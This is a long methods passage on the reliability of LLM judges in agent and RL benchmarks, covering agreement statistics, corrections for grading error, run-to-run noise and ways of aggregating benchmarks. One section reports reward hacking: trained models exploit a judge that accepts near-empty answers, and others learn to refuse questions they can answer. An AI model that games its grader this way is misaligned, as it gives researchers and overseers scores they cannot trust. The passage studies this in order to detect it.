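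Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, trained a tool-using agent with rewards from an LLM judge and checked the judge against human labels on 100 attempts, but they report only raw agreement. The judge agreed with the human labels on 89% of verdicts about the quality of the answer, 83% about whether the tool results supported it, and 81% about whether those results were sufficient. They conclude that the judge is reliable, which may be true, but they don't say how many of the 100 attempts people approved. If people approved 80, a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them 80% of the time.

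People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely we can expect a judge to match them. In Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, nine annotators watched recordings of agents operating phone apps and decided whether each task had succeeded. Any two of them agreed on 88.4% of the recordings. About half of the attempts had succeeded, so the kappa is roughly 0.77. A judge that agrees with a single annotator at the same rate is doing as well as another annotator would.

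### What comparisons of judges have found

EvoBrowseComp tested nine judge settings on 800 answers from its own experiments. Two experts labelled the answers independently and then discussed their differences. The Spearman correlation between judge and experts, which compares rank orders, ranged from 0.730 for Kimi-K2.6 without extended reasoning to 0.864 for GLM-5 without extended reasoning. Turning on extended reasoning raised Kimi's correlation to 0.843 but slightly lowered the correlations for GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

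For right-or-wrong labels, this correlation is close to kappa when the judge and the people accept about the same number of answers. If both accepted 30%, GLM-5 disagreed with the experts on about 46 of the 800 answers and Kimi on about 91. The choice of judge clearly mattered, but GLM-5 beat the runner-up by only about six answers. The paper doesn't report how often the two experts agreed before their discussion, so we can't tell how close GLM-5's correlation of 0.864 comes to the level of agreement between people.

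GLM-5 was also one of the models tested. A judge might favour its own family's answers, but GLM-5 finished fourth in English, so any favouritism did not make it the winner. The study of phone agents tested for this bias directly. A Qwen judge wrongly approved a Qwen agent's failed attempts 8.8 points less often than its treatment of other agents would suggest, and a GPT-5-mini judge showed no clear difference. This evidence comes from only two judges, but a sample that includes every method would reveal any such bias.

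*EvoBrowseComp* could safely use a correlation because its labels had two values. On a finer scale, a correlation can mislead, as Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Judge's Verdict*. A judge that always scores answers 0.3 points lower than people do correlates perfectly with them but may never give the same score. Han and colleagues had three people score each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference, and tested 54 models as judges. The scores from 36 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human average, but only 27 of these models also agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. The average kappa between people was 0.80.

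Neither a judge's size nor how new it was predicted whether it passed. For example, Gemma-3-27B had a kappa of 0.81, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a kappa of 0.77. The passing threshold is somewhat arbitrary because it is based on the spread among only three pairs of annotators. Under a stricter threshold, 18 judges would have passed, and under a looser one, 29 to 33 would have.

One of the 27 was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge in Dong and colleagues' protocol, with a kappa of 0.785. This result is reassuring for questions like those in HotpotQA, which supplied 342 of the answers, but the study included no mathematics. Dong and colleagues score HotpotQA with token F1 and use the judge for mathematics, so the study doesn't validate the judge on the task they use it for.

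Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges through about 541,000 judgments to see whether consistent judges are also right. The judges chose the better of two responses rather than marking answers against a reference, so swapping the order shows whether a judge still picks the same response. Qwen 3 8B repeated its own verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time. With the order swapped, an unbiased judge would choose each position 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a smaller position bias.

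A judge that checks an answer against a reference isn't comparing two answers side by side, so the size of this bias doesn't carry over to benchmark grading. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong there too. A judge that rejects every answer longer than one sentence will do so on every run, so repeating the grading would show only that the judge is consistent.

Norman and colleagues also found that on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Much of this gap probably arises because their raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, while kappa includes them. On RewardBench, where every comparison has a winner, the average gap was only 10 points. They attribute the MT-Bench gap to chance agreement of about one third, but by their own formula, 85% raw agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78, and they report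 about 0.48.

Their comparison across tasks is more useful for choosing a judge. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the better response is objectively correct. So how well a model judges chat is a poor guide to how well it judges factual correctness. Performance carries over better between similar tasks. When the team studying phone agents picked the best of 30 judges on five benchmarks and tested it on a sixth, it was on average 2.2 points less accurate than the best judge on that sixth benchmark.

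In that study, accuracy ranged from 76% to 91% across the 30 combinations of judging method and model, and switching judges moved agents by up to 13 places in the ranking. The elaborate methods were no better than a plain prompt with a selection of screenshots, which used about a sixth as many tokens as one of them. Judges using different models also tended to err in opposite directions. Among the attempts that at least four of five methods got wrong, GPT-5-mini rejected successes in 30 of 48 cases, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B accepted failures in 71 of 78.

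There is a strong case for using an LLM judge when a correct answer can take many forms. A good judge agrees with people nearly as well as people agree with each other, while word-matching rules can do worse by 20 points or more on the same answers. Even rules written for a single task make mistakes. The AndroidWorld benchmark's built-in checker agreed with human annotators on 94.6% of attempts, only slightly more than the best judge's 92.2%. However, a judge's errors are harder to predict. The source code for exact match shows which correct answers it will miss, but finding a judge's weak spots requires a labelled sample.

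### When the judge also gave the rewards

These checks assume that the agent has no incentive to exploit the judge's weaknesses. It does have one if the same judge supplied the training reward, because RL makes whatever the judge accepts more likely. A high score from that judge may then mean that the agent has become better at the task, or that it has learned to produce outputs that this judge accepts.

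The crudest weakness of LLM judges is that they can accept answers with almost no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that many strong judges mark a lone punctuation mark or an opening phrase as correct, even when given the reference answer. Retraining a judge on such examples made it far more resistant. Lyu, Zhao and Qin found that a judge's ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. When they used two judges as rewards, models exploited the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three training runs and the other in one. They had deliberately taught the models these bad habits beforehand, and three control runs without that step showed no exploitation. The risk therefore depends on the model as well as the judge. Reading a few dozen high-scoring answers after training will usually reveal any exploitation.

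Another effect is harder to spot by reading. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which models with seven or eight billion parameters learned to answer factual questions or to say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. Some models learned from the answer key and others from LLM judges, most of which saw no reference answer.

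Qwen3.5-9B, used as a judge, gave low scores to answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. Yue and Vance had set a strict threshold that accepted only the highest-scoring 35% of answers. Of the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered twelve about such capitals, but the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, on questions that were not in the training set, Llama declined to name 98% of the former states' capitals it had previously answered correctly. It still named the capitals of present-day states. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the correct capital for about 95% of the questions it had declined, so training had suppressed the answers without erasing them.

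To confirm the cause, they edited only the verdicts on those twelve answers, using a more lenient version of the judge. On new questions, Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Mistakes about single answers spread much less to new questions. Judges rewarded their own model's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones. Preferences about form did spread. In all eight runs that tested it, a reward for long answers led to longer answers on new questions.

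If the Qwen judge had also marked the final test, most of these refusals would have looked like progress. At this threshold it rejects more than half of the correct answers about former states, and replacing a rejected answer with a refusal raises the score from 0 to 0.5. Measured against the correct answers, Llama's score on PopQA, the question set it trained on, fell from 80.7 before training to 69.0 after. Using a different judge for the test might not expose such a loss either, since judges from different companies made similar errors. When a majority vote of five judges set the rewards, the models still lost 85% and 95% of the former-states category.

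Showing the judge the reference answer helped. Models trained with such a judge never refused to name a capital they knew. Most agent papers grade with a reference and few let the agent abstain, so they are less at risk than these experiments might suggest. Open-ended tasks with no reference are more vulnerable, because the grade depends on the judge's own criteria for a good answer.

Yue, Wang and colleagues used different graders to train and test ParaAgent. A Qwen model judged answers during training, GPT-4.1 graded the ToolBench test, and a program scored a second benchmark, API-Bank. ParaAgent beat the best baseline on ToolBench by 59.9% to 55.5% and tied with an earlier agent on API-Bank at 24%. API-Bank has only 50 tasks, so the tie is no real evidence against the new method, but the ToolBench lead depends entirely on a language model's grading.

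A rule-based checker can also serve as both the training reward and the test grader. The team studying phone agents trained the same model with four different rewards and tested every result with AndroidWorld's built-in checker. The agent trained with that checker succeeded on 54.6% of the easier tasks, and those trained with three LLM judges succeeded on 39.9% to 45.4%. The team points out that the agents rank in the same order as the accuracy of their rewards. But only the top agent was trained and tested with the same checker, which rejects about one in eight real successes. Part of its 9-point lead over the next best agent may therefore come from learning what that checker accepts. The comparison among the three judges doesn't have this problem, because none of them graded the test.

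If every method in a table trained on the same reward, scoring them with the grader used in training is less of a worry, though a method that optimises harder may exploit a weakness in the grader that the others don't. When the rewards differ, or when some scores come from other papers, researchers should mark the final answers with a grader that none of the methods trained on, and have people again label a sample of answers from each method. If a method's lead is much larger under the training grader than in the human labels, the lead comes at least partly from learning what that grader rewards.

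## How grading errors create or hide a gap

Once people have labelled a sample of answers, researchers can work out how much the judge's mistakes change a score and whether those mistakes could explain a method's lead.

### From the true score to the observed score

A judge can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Its sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of truly wrong answers that it rejects. If a share q of a method's answers is correct, then

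observed score = q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × (1 − specificity)

The first term covers the correct answers that the judge accepts, and the second covers the wrong answers that get past it.

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, publish the counts needed to try this out. They collected questions about South Korean fire-safety regulations from a public petition portal and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o also served as the judge, marking the answers against the fire agency's official replies. Two of the researchers marked answers too. As percentages of all the answers that both people and the judge marked, the results were:

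| | People: correct | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| Judge rejects | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

The judge agrees with people on 88.3% of the answers, but it scores the system at 62.1%, while people score it at 72.0%. The judge's sensitivity is 61.2/72.0 = 0.85 and its specificity is 27.1/28.0 = 0.968. With these values, the formula gives the judge's score of 0.72 × 0.85 + 0.28 × 0.032 = 0.621.

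In almost all the errors, the judge rejected a correct answer. Many official replies were short, and the judge tended to reject answers that gave more specific detail than the reply. The judge was grading answers from its own model, and any preference for its own writing was too weak to offset this strictness.

A judge doesn't have one fixed bias, however. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the direction depends on the true score. The two kinds of error cancel when

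q = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

and the judge overrates systems below that point and underrates those above it. For the fire-safety judge the point is 18%, so on a benchmark where a system gets only 10% right, the same error rates would make its score slightly too high. For a lenient judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the point is 75%.

### Equal errors shrink a gap, unequal errors shift it

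Suppose the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for two methods. Subtracting one observed score from the other removes the constant part of the formula and leaves

observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the fire-safety judge, the factor is 0.82, so a true lead of 5 points appears as 4.1. The better method still scores higher on average as long as the factor is above zero. It is zero for a judge that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often.

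The measured gap shrinks to 0.82 of its true size, but the noise in the scores stays about the same, so detecting the same true difference takes about 1.5 times as many questions (1/0.82² ≈ 1.5).

Grading errors are more misleading when their rates differ between methods. Suppose a second method also has a true score of 72%, but its answers are shorter and closer in form to the official answers, so the judge marks 90% of its correct answers as correct instead of 85%. Its observed score is 0.72 × 0.90 + 0.28 × 0.032 = 0.657. It appears 3.6 points better than the first method, although the two are equally good.

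The same mechanism can hide a real gain. A method with a true accuracy of 76% would score 61.6% if it wrote long answers and the judge recognised only 80% of the correct ones. It would then seem to trail the 72% system by half a point.

Which error rate matters more depends on how hard the benchmark is. This table shows the false gap, in points, between two equally good methods when one of the judge's rates differs by 5 points between them:

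| True score of both methods | Sensitivity differs by 5 points | Specificity differs by 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 72% | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 0.5 |

On a very hard test such as HLE, where most answers are wrong, the main risk is that the judge accepts one method's wrong answers because they sound convincing. Most answers on MATH500 are correct, so the larger risk there is that the judge fails to recognise one method's correct answers. In Zhang and colleagues' table, RAPO leads AEPO by 0.7 points on MATH500. If both methods truly scored about 81%, the judge could produce that lead by accepting one percentage point more of RAPO's correct answers than of AEPO's.

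### Correcting a score

Solving the formula for q gives an estimate of the true score:

corrected score = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the fire-safety system, the corrected score is (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.589/0.818 = 0.72. The correction had to recover 72% here because the error rates and the score come from the same answers. The correction is useful when people label a calibration sample and the judge alone marks the rest.

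The estimator goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests for disease, which have the same two kinds of error. Lee and colleagues combine it with an interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the score. Suppose the judge marks n test answers, and the separate calibration sample contains m₁ correct answers and m₀ wrong ones. Writing p for the observed score, q for the corrected one, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity,

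standard error = √[ p(1 − p)/n + q² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − q)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)

The 95% interval is roughly the corrected score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Lee and colleagues also add one success and one failure to each calibration count, so that a judge with no errors in a small sample isn't treated as perfect. They add about two of each to the test count and shift the interval's centre slightly. In their simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones, the corrected interval contained the true score about 95% of the time. The interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except near the point where the judge's errors cancel.

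With the fire-safety error rates, 500 test answers and 200 labelled answers in their natural mix (144 correct and 56 wrong), the simple correction formula gives a score of 72.0 ± 7.5 points. Without correction, the interval is narrower, at 62.1 ± 4.3 points, but it excludes the true score.

A different mix of labelled answers can narrow the corrected interval. For an accurate judge, Lee and colleagues derive the approximate rule

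m₀ = m₁ × (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

They suggest first labelling about ten answers of each kind to estimate the error rates, then using the rule to divide the rest of the budget. In the example, the rule calls for 156 correct answers and 44 wrong ones, which gives an interval of ±7.4 points. An equal split gives ±8.1, but the natural mix was already nearly as good as the rule's. The rule is also hard to follow because nobody knows whether an answer is correct until a person has marked it. Selecting answers by the judge's verdict instead would bias the estimated error rates unless the researchers reweighted the sample.

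The 200 human labels alone would give an interval of ±6.2 points, narrower than the corrected judge's interval with 500 test answers. Even with unlimited test answers, the corrected interval would only shrink to ±5.4, because the size of the labelled sample limits how precisely the judge's error rates can be estimated. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats human labels alone. On chat comparisons from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they assessed was accurate enough to do so, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for judges, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Agent benchmarks rarely have more than a few hundred questions, so a team that can label 200 answers per method should also calculate the score from human labels alone.

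The correction assumes that the judge's error rates on correct answers and on wrong answers are the same in the calibration sample as in the test. The share of correct answers can differ between the two sets. This is the main advantage over a simpler correction, which adds the average difference between human and judge marks to the observed score and becomes biased when the shares differ. If the labelled answers are a random sample of a method's own test answers, the shares match on average and the simpler correction is also valid.

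The assumption fails if answer length or style affects the judge and differs between the two sets. In that case, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long answers. They also treat the human labels as correct, so annotators' mistakes carry over into the corrected score.

### One correction for all methods cannot repair a ranking

Answers from different RL methods may well differ in length and style, so error rates measured on one method's answers may not apply to another's. Suppose researchers label only the first method's answers in the 72% example and apply its error rates to both methods. The second method's corrected score is then 76.4%, and the false lead grows from 3.6 to 4.4 points. A shared correction enlarges every gap by the same factor, whether or not the gap is real, and cannot change the methods' ranking.

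Separate corrections can change the order, but they add noise to every score. Lee and colleagues tested this on six chat models whose true order they knew from human votes. They repeatedly split the votes at random into a calibration part and a test part, and counted how often the estimated order was exactly right:

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
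| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

With GPT-4.1 the uncorrected order was usually right already, and a correction based on few labels made it worse. More labels reversed that.

### Checking the gap itself

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, argues that researchers should validate the difference they plan to report, because a grader's overall accuracy says little about it. Define a method's signed error as the share of all its answers that the judge wrongly accepts minus the share that it wrongly rejects. Then

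observed gap − true gap = signed error of A − signed error of B

The fire-safety system's signed error is 0.9 − 10.8 = −9.9 points, and the imagined second method's is 0.9 − 7.2 = −6.3 points. The difference between these errors is the false lead of 3.6 points.

Crayton's experiment compares prompts rather than training methods, but the structure is the same. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, then received follow-up prompts that either neutrally asked them to reconsider or pressured them to answer. An automatic grader, combining rules with an LLM judge for unclear cases, flagged responses that made unsupported claims about the invented subject. A separate language model supplied the reference labels, so the experiment shows how two automatic graders can disagree about a gap, but not how far either is from human judgment.

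The grader agreed with the reference labels on 92% of 288 responses and had an F1 of 0.916 for its flags. But the share of harmless responses it flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts. With only 48 responses per prompt, that spread could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

The clearer evidence comes from 300 matched cases, in which the same model answered the same question under each prompt. According to the automatic grader, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points over the neutral prompt. The increase was 2.3 points under the reference labels (interval −3.2 to 7.8), so the grader overstated the effect by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). The gaps in two other comparisons kept their direction under the reference labels, though one shrank from 11.3 to 7.0 points while the other hardly changed.

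Crayton also tried correcting each prompt's score separately, using the 48 labelled responses per prompt. For the comparison with a 7.0-point difference under the reference labels, the corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to be of use for a headline result. Labelling matched cases directly was far more informative.

Crayton's seven-step protocol applies to RL methods with little change. Before seeing the results, the researchers decide how much distortion they can accept. They draw a random set of questions, have people blindly label both methods' answers to each one, following the procedure described earlier, and publish the four counts for each method separately. Then they calculate the gap on these answers twice, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the human labels, and report the difference between the two gaps with an interval.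 They repeat the check whenever the judge, prompt or set of methods changes.

Estimating how much the judge distorts a small gap takes many labels. If the judge is wrong on a share e of each method's answers, and people label m answers per method, the standard error of the estimated distortion is roughly √(2e/m), provided the judge's errors on the two methods are unrelated. The fire-safety judge is wrong on 11.7% of answers, so 200 labels per method would give the distortion to within ±6.7 points with 95% confidence. Narrowing that to ±2 points would take about 2,200 labels per method, or about 580 if the judge were wrong on only 3% of answers.

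People need to label a factual question only if the two methods gave different final answers or the judge gave them different verdicts. Any other factual question adds nothing to the gap, whether the judge or a person marks it.

### When the judge changes

Two judges can agree on most answers and still produce clearly different scores. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ARE-bench*, test agents on requests taken from real research projects and grade each result against a checklist of about 16 items. To see how much the judge matters, they had two models grade the same 9,874 items:

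| | Qwen3.8-Flash: pass | Qwen3.8-Flash: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: pass | 8,043 | 67 | 8,110 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash: fail | 648 | 1,116 | 1,764 |
| Total | 8,691 | 1,183 | 9,874 |

The two judges agree on 92.8% of the verdicts, but the pass rate is 82.1% with DeepSeek and 88.0% with Qwen. Two judges' pass rates can differ by at most the share of verdicts on which they disagree, which is 7.2% here. The actual difference of 5.9 points is close to that limit because Qwen gave the pass in 648 of the 715 disagreements.

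The order of the agents barely depended on the judge. On 20 tasks that all seven agents had attempted, the two rankings by average checklist score had a Spearman correlation of 0.964. With no ties, this means that only one pair of adjacent agents swapped places. The formula for equal errors predicts this stability, since a judge that is equally strict with every agent lowers all the scores without changing their order.

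The result is less reassuring for comparisons of RL methods, which usually score close together. On the full benchmark, the agents' average checklist scores range from 79.7% to 92.7%, so most of them are easy to tell apart, and the changes in rank mainly involved agents ranked next to each other. The ranking was also slightly less stable under the benchmark's stricter measure, which counts a task as solved only if every item passes. The average correlation between judges was 0.90 for that measure and 0.95 for the checklist score.

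Lin and colleagues have no human labels yet, so we can't tell which of the two judges is more accurate. Agreement between judges wouldn't show that either is accurate, as Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *EnterpriseClawBench*, a benchmark of office tasks. On visual outputs such as slides and web pages, the main judge's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with a second judge's, but −0.26 with people's scores on the 24 visual outputs that people also rated. With so few outputs, the true correlation with people could be from about −0.6 to 0.2, but even 0.2 would be poor. The main judge did much better on text outputs, where its correlation with people was 0.79.

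Every row in a table of RL methods needs the same judge. If Lin and colleagues had graded one agent with DeepSeek and an equally good one with Qwen, the second would have scored about 6 points higher because of the judge alone. That is nearly as large as the gap between the highest and lowest averages in Zhang and colleagues' table. Zhang and colleagues apparently copied scores from Dong and colleagues. Unless they graded RAPO's mathematics answers with the same judge and prompt that produced those scores, part of RAPO's lead could come from the judge.

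Scores from different judges are easy to make comparable if the answers were saved, because regrading 500 answers with one judge takes 500 short calls and no new training. Without the answers, a score from another judge can serve as background but shouldn't decide a ranking.

### Judging preferences is less stable

Rankings depend more on the judge when there is no reference answer. In Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding user prompts, the judge decides which of two open-ended answers is better. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), four judges compared ten models with a fixed baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Claude Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of the model pairs in opposite orders. Gemini was also the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B. Part of the disagreement may come from the set-up, because a length limit cut off some of the longer answers and judges may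 have treated these differently. On AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark, the judges agreed much more.

An overall score can also stay nearly the same while many individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) kept two models' answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts fixed and changed only the judge. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the overall score by 0.2 points but changed the verdict (win, loss or tie) on 38% of the prompts. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the verdict on 35% and lowered the score by 4 points.

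These figures shouldn't be applied to questions with a reference answer, where a judge only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Without a reference, two sensible judges can prefer different essays because one favors brevity and the other detail. The preference studies are the better guide for agents that write reports or make slides.

### Running the same judge again

A judge's verdict on the same comparison may also change between runs, even at temperature 0, for the same numerical reasons as an agent's output. Ayyagari ran each judge ten times on identical answers at temperature 0 and measured the flip rate, the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison. On Arena-Hard, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On AlpacaEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 9.7%. With Gemini as the judge,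 the verdict never changed on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons but changed often on the rest.

Most of these flips cancel out in the total. With Gemini as the judge, the top one, top three and top five models were the same in all ten runs. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs, because the models in the middle had close scores.

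The choice of prompts mattered more than the judge's inconsistency. Ayyagari resampled the Arena-Hard prompts to see which adjacent models in Gemini's ranking of ten could be told apart. Six of the nine adjacent pairs could not be told apart, whether the judge's run-to-run noise was averaged out or included.

Yorke's judge was less consistent. Repeated runs of the default GPT-4.1 set-up gave scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but on average 21.2% of prompts had a different outcome from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the total hardly changed. Each outcome combines the verdicts from showing the two answers in both orders, and a small change in either verdict can turn a tie into a win, which may partly explain why the rate is higher than Ayyagari's. The changes were concentrated in close calls. On a rerun, 43% of exact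 ties changed, compared with about 5% of prompts with a clear winner.

A one-point difference can change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Yorke ranked the three identical runs against Arena-Hard's published results for 27 other models, and GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th.

For right-or-wrong verdicts, the flip rate f shows how much noise the judge adds to a gap between two methods on n questions:

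standard error from regrading = √(f/n)

At a flip rate of 5%, this noise is 1.0 point with 500 questions and 2.0 points with 125. Marking against a reference answer should produce fewer close calls and so a lower flip rate, but none of these studies measured that rate. If researchers grade every test run separately, the spread between runs already includes this noise, so adding it separately would count it twice.

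A prompt that makes the judge more consistent can also change the score. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to give only its verdict, without reasoning first, a rerun changed 5.6% of the outcomes instead of 21.2%. But the overall score fell by 4.1 points, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Averaging several gradings reduces random flips, but it can't remove a difference in strictness like the one between Lin and colleagues' two judges. Grading one test run twice is enough to estimate f, the share of outcomes that change between gradings. If √(f/n) is small compared with the gap, where n is the number of graded outcomes, the remaining budget is better spent on human labels.

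## Combining benchmarks: mean scores, mean ranks and wins

After grading, each method has one score per benchmark, and most papers reduce these scores to a single number. How they do this can change which method looks better. In Zhang and colleagues' table, GRPO's mean score over ten benchmarks is 1.6 points higher than DAPO's. But if we rank GRPO, DAPO, Tree-GRPO and ARPO on each benchmark and average the ranks, DAPO has a better mean rank than GRPO.

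### Five summaries

Suppose there are K benchmarks and m methods, and benchmark k has nₖ questions. A method's score on that benchmark is xₖ.

| Summary | Calculation | What it treats as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over benchmarks | Σ xₖ / K | a point on any benchmark |
| Mean over questions | Σ nₖxₖ / Σ nₖ | a question from any benchmark |
| Mean rank | average of the method's ranks on the K benchmarks | a place in the order, however large the gap |
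| Number of wins | count of benchmarks on which the method comes first | a first place; second and last both count as zero |
| Interquartile mean | average of the middle half of the method's scores | a point, but only in the middle half |

The usual definition of a rank, given for example by Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, is

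rank = 1 + (number of methods with a higher score) + ½ × (number of other methods with the same score)

The best method therefore has rank 1, and two methods that tie for first both have rank 1.5.

The mean over benchmarks and the mean over questions can rank methods differently when benchmarks differ in size. AIME24, AIME25, Bamboogle and MATH500 have 685 questions in total, 500 of them in MATH500. GRPO's mean over the four benchmarks is almost 2 points higher than DAPO's. Over all 685 questions, however, DAPO scores 67.9% and GRPO 67.0%, because DAPO did better on MATH500.

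An average can also hide unequal weights. Zhang and colleagues' second table, which covers web tasks, lists scores for the three difficulty levels of GAIA and WebWalkerQA alongside their overall scores. For the two untrained models, the printed average is the mean of all ten cells, which counts GAIA and WebWalkerQA four times each and the other two benchmarks once. The printed averages for the trained baselines are 0.7 to 1.6 points lower than this method gives, so it's unclear how they were calculated. AEPO is ahead of ARPO in the printed averages, 15.9 to 15.3. A plain mean of the four benchmarks' overall scores reverses that order, with 23.6 for ARPO and 23.4 for AEPO.

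Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean in their 2021 paper on deep reinforcement learning, where researchers first rescale the scores on each game. The interquartile mean works badly on raw benchmark scores because it mostly discards the easiest and hardest benchmarks instead of unusual results. It can also discard different benchmarks for different methods. For example, it discards GRPO's 19.1 on MuSiQue, which is in the lowest quarter of GRPO's scores, but keeps DAPO's 27.0 on the same benchmark. GRPO's lead over DAPO then grows from 1.6 points to 4.0. Taking the interquartile mean of the ten differences between the two methods instead gives a lead of 1.5.

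Counting wins ignores most of the results table. Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, gives the example of one algorithm that comes first on one dataset and second on four, and another that comes first on two and third on three. The second algorithm has more wins, but the first has the better mean rank (1.8 against 2.2). Painsky proposes estimating the chance that an algorithm will win on a new dataset by giving some weight to second and lower places. In the version that guards against the worst case and uses only the top two places, the weight on second places is 1/(2K + 2) for K benchmarks, or less than 5% for ten, so the result is nearly the same as counting wins. A second version sets the weights from the data.

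### Why use ranks at all

The case for ranks goes back to a 2006 paper by Janez Demšar on comparing classifiers over many datasets. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) summarises Demšar's argument that a rank-based test doesn't need scores on different datasets to be comparable, doesn't assume a normal distribution, and is robust to outliers.

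All three reasons apply to the running example. Its columns mix F1 scores with an LLM judge's verdicts, so a point doesn't mean the same thing in every column. The eight methods span 17.1 points on 2Wiki but only 2.7 on GSM8K, which gives 2Wiki about six times as much influence on differences in the mean. Most of the 2Wiki range comes from DAPO's score of 25.8, which is odd because Zhang and colleagues report 36.1 for DAPO with a smaller model from the same family. If the 25.8 is a mistake, it lowers DAPO's mean score by more than a point, but it can lower DAPO's rank by only a few places on one benchmark.

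### Four methods, ranked

These are the ranks of four of the methods, calculated as if the other rows of the table did not exist:

| Benchmark | GRPO | DAPO | Tree-GRPO | ARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2Wiki | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| MuSiQue | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Bamboogle | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| WebWalkerQA | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| AIME24 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| AIME25 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
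| MATH500 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| GSM8K | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| MATH | 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Mean rank** | **3.10** | **2.95** | **2.05** | **1.90** |
| Mean score | 46.7 | 45.1 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

ARPO ranks first and Tree-GRPO second on both mean score and mean rank. Tree-GRPO has the most wins, with 3.5 to ARPO's 3 if a tie counts as half a win. GRPO and DAPO swap places between the two means.

Ranks ignore the size of a gap, which limits the effect of an outlier but can make a small gap count for more than a large one. DAPO is 14.9 points behind GRPO on 2Wiki, but only one rank below it, because neither of the other two methods scored between them. On MATH500, Tree-GRPO and ARPO both scored between DAPO and GRPO, so DAPO's 2.4-point lead over GRPO counts as three ranks. If DAPO had scored 40.6 on 2Wiki, just below GRPO, its mean score would have been 1.5 points higher, but its mean rank would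 have been the same.

One AIME question can affect a method's rank as much as those 14.9 points. GRPO solved eight problems on AIME25, while Tree-GRPO and ARPO each solved nine. One more correct answer would have moved GRPO from rank 3 into a three-way tie at rank 2.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues object to mean ranks for this reason. They imagine a method with a 90% chance of losing by a trivial amount and a 10% chance of a major gain. Many people would prefer it, but its mean rank would be poor.

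### The other rows change the order

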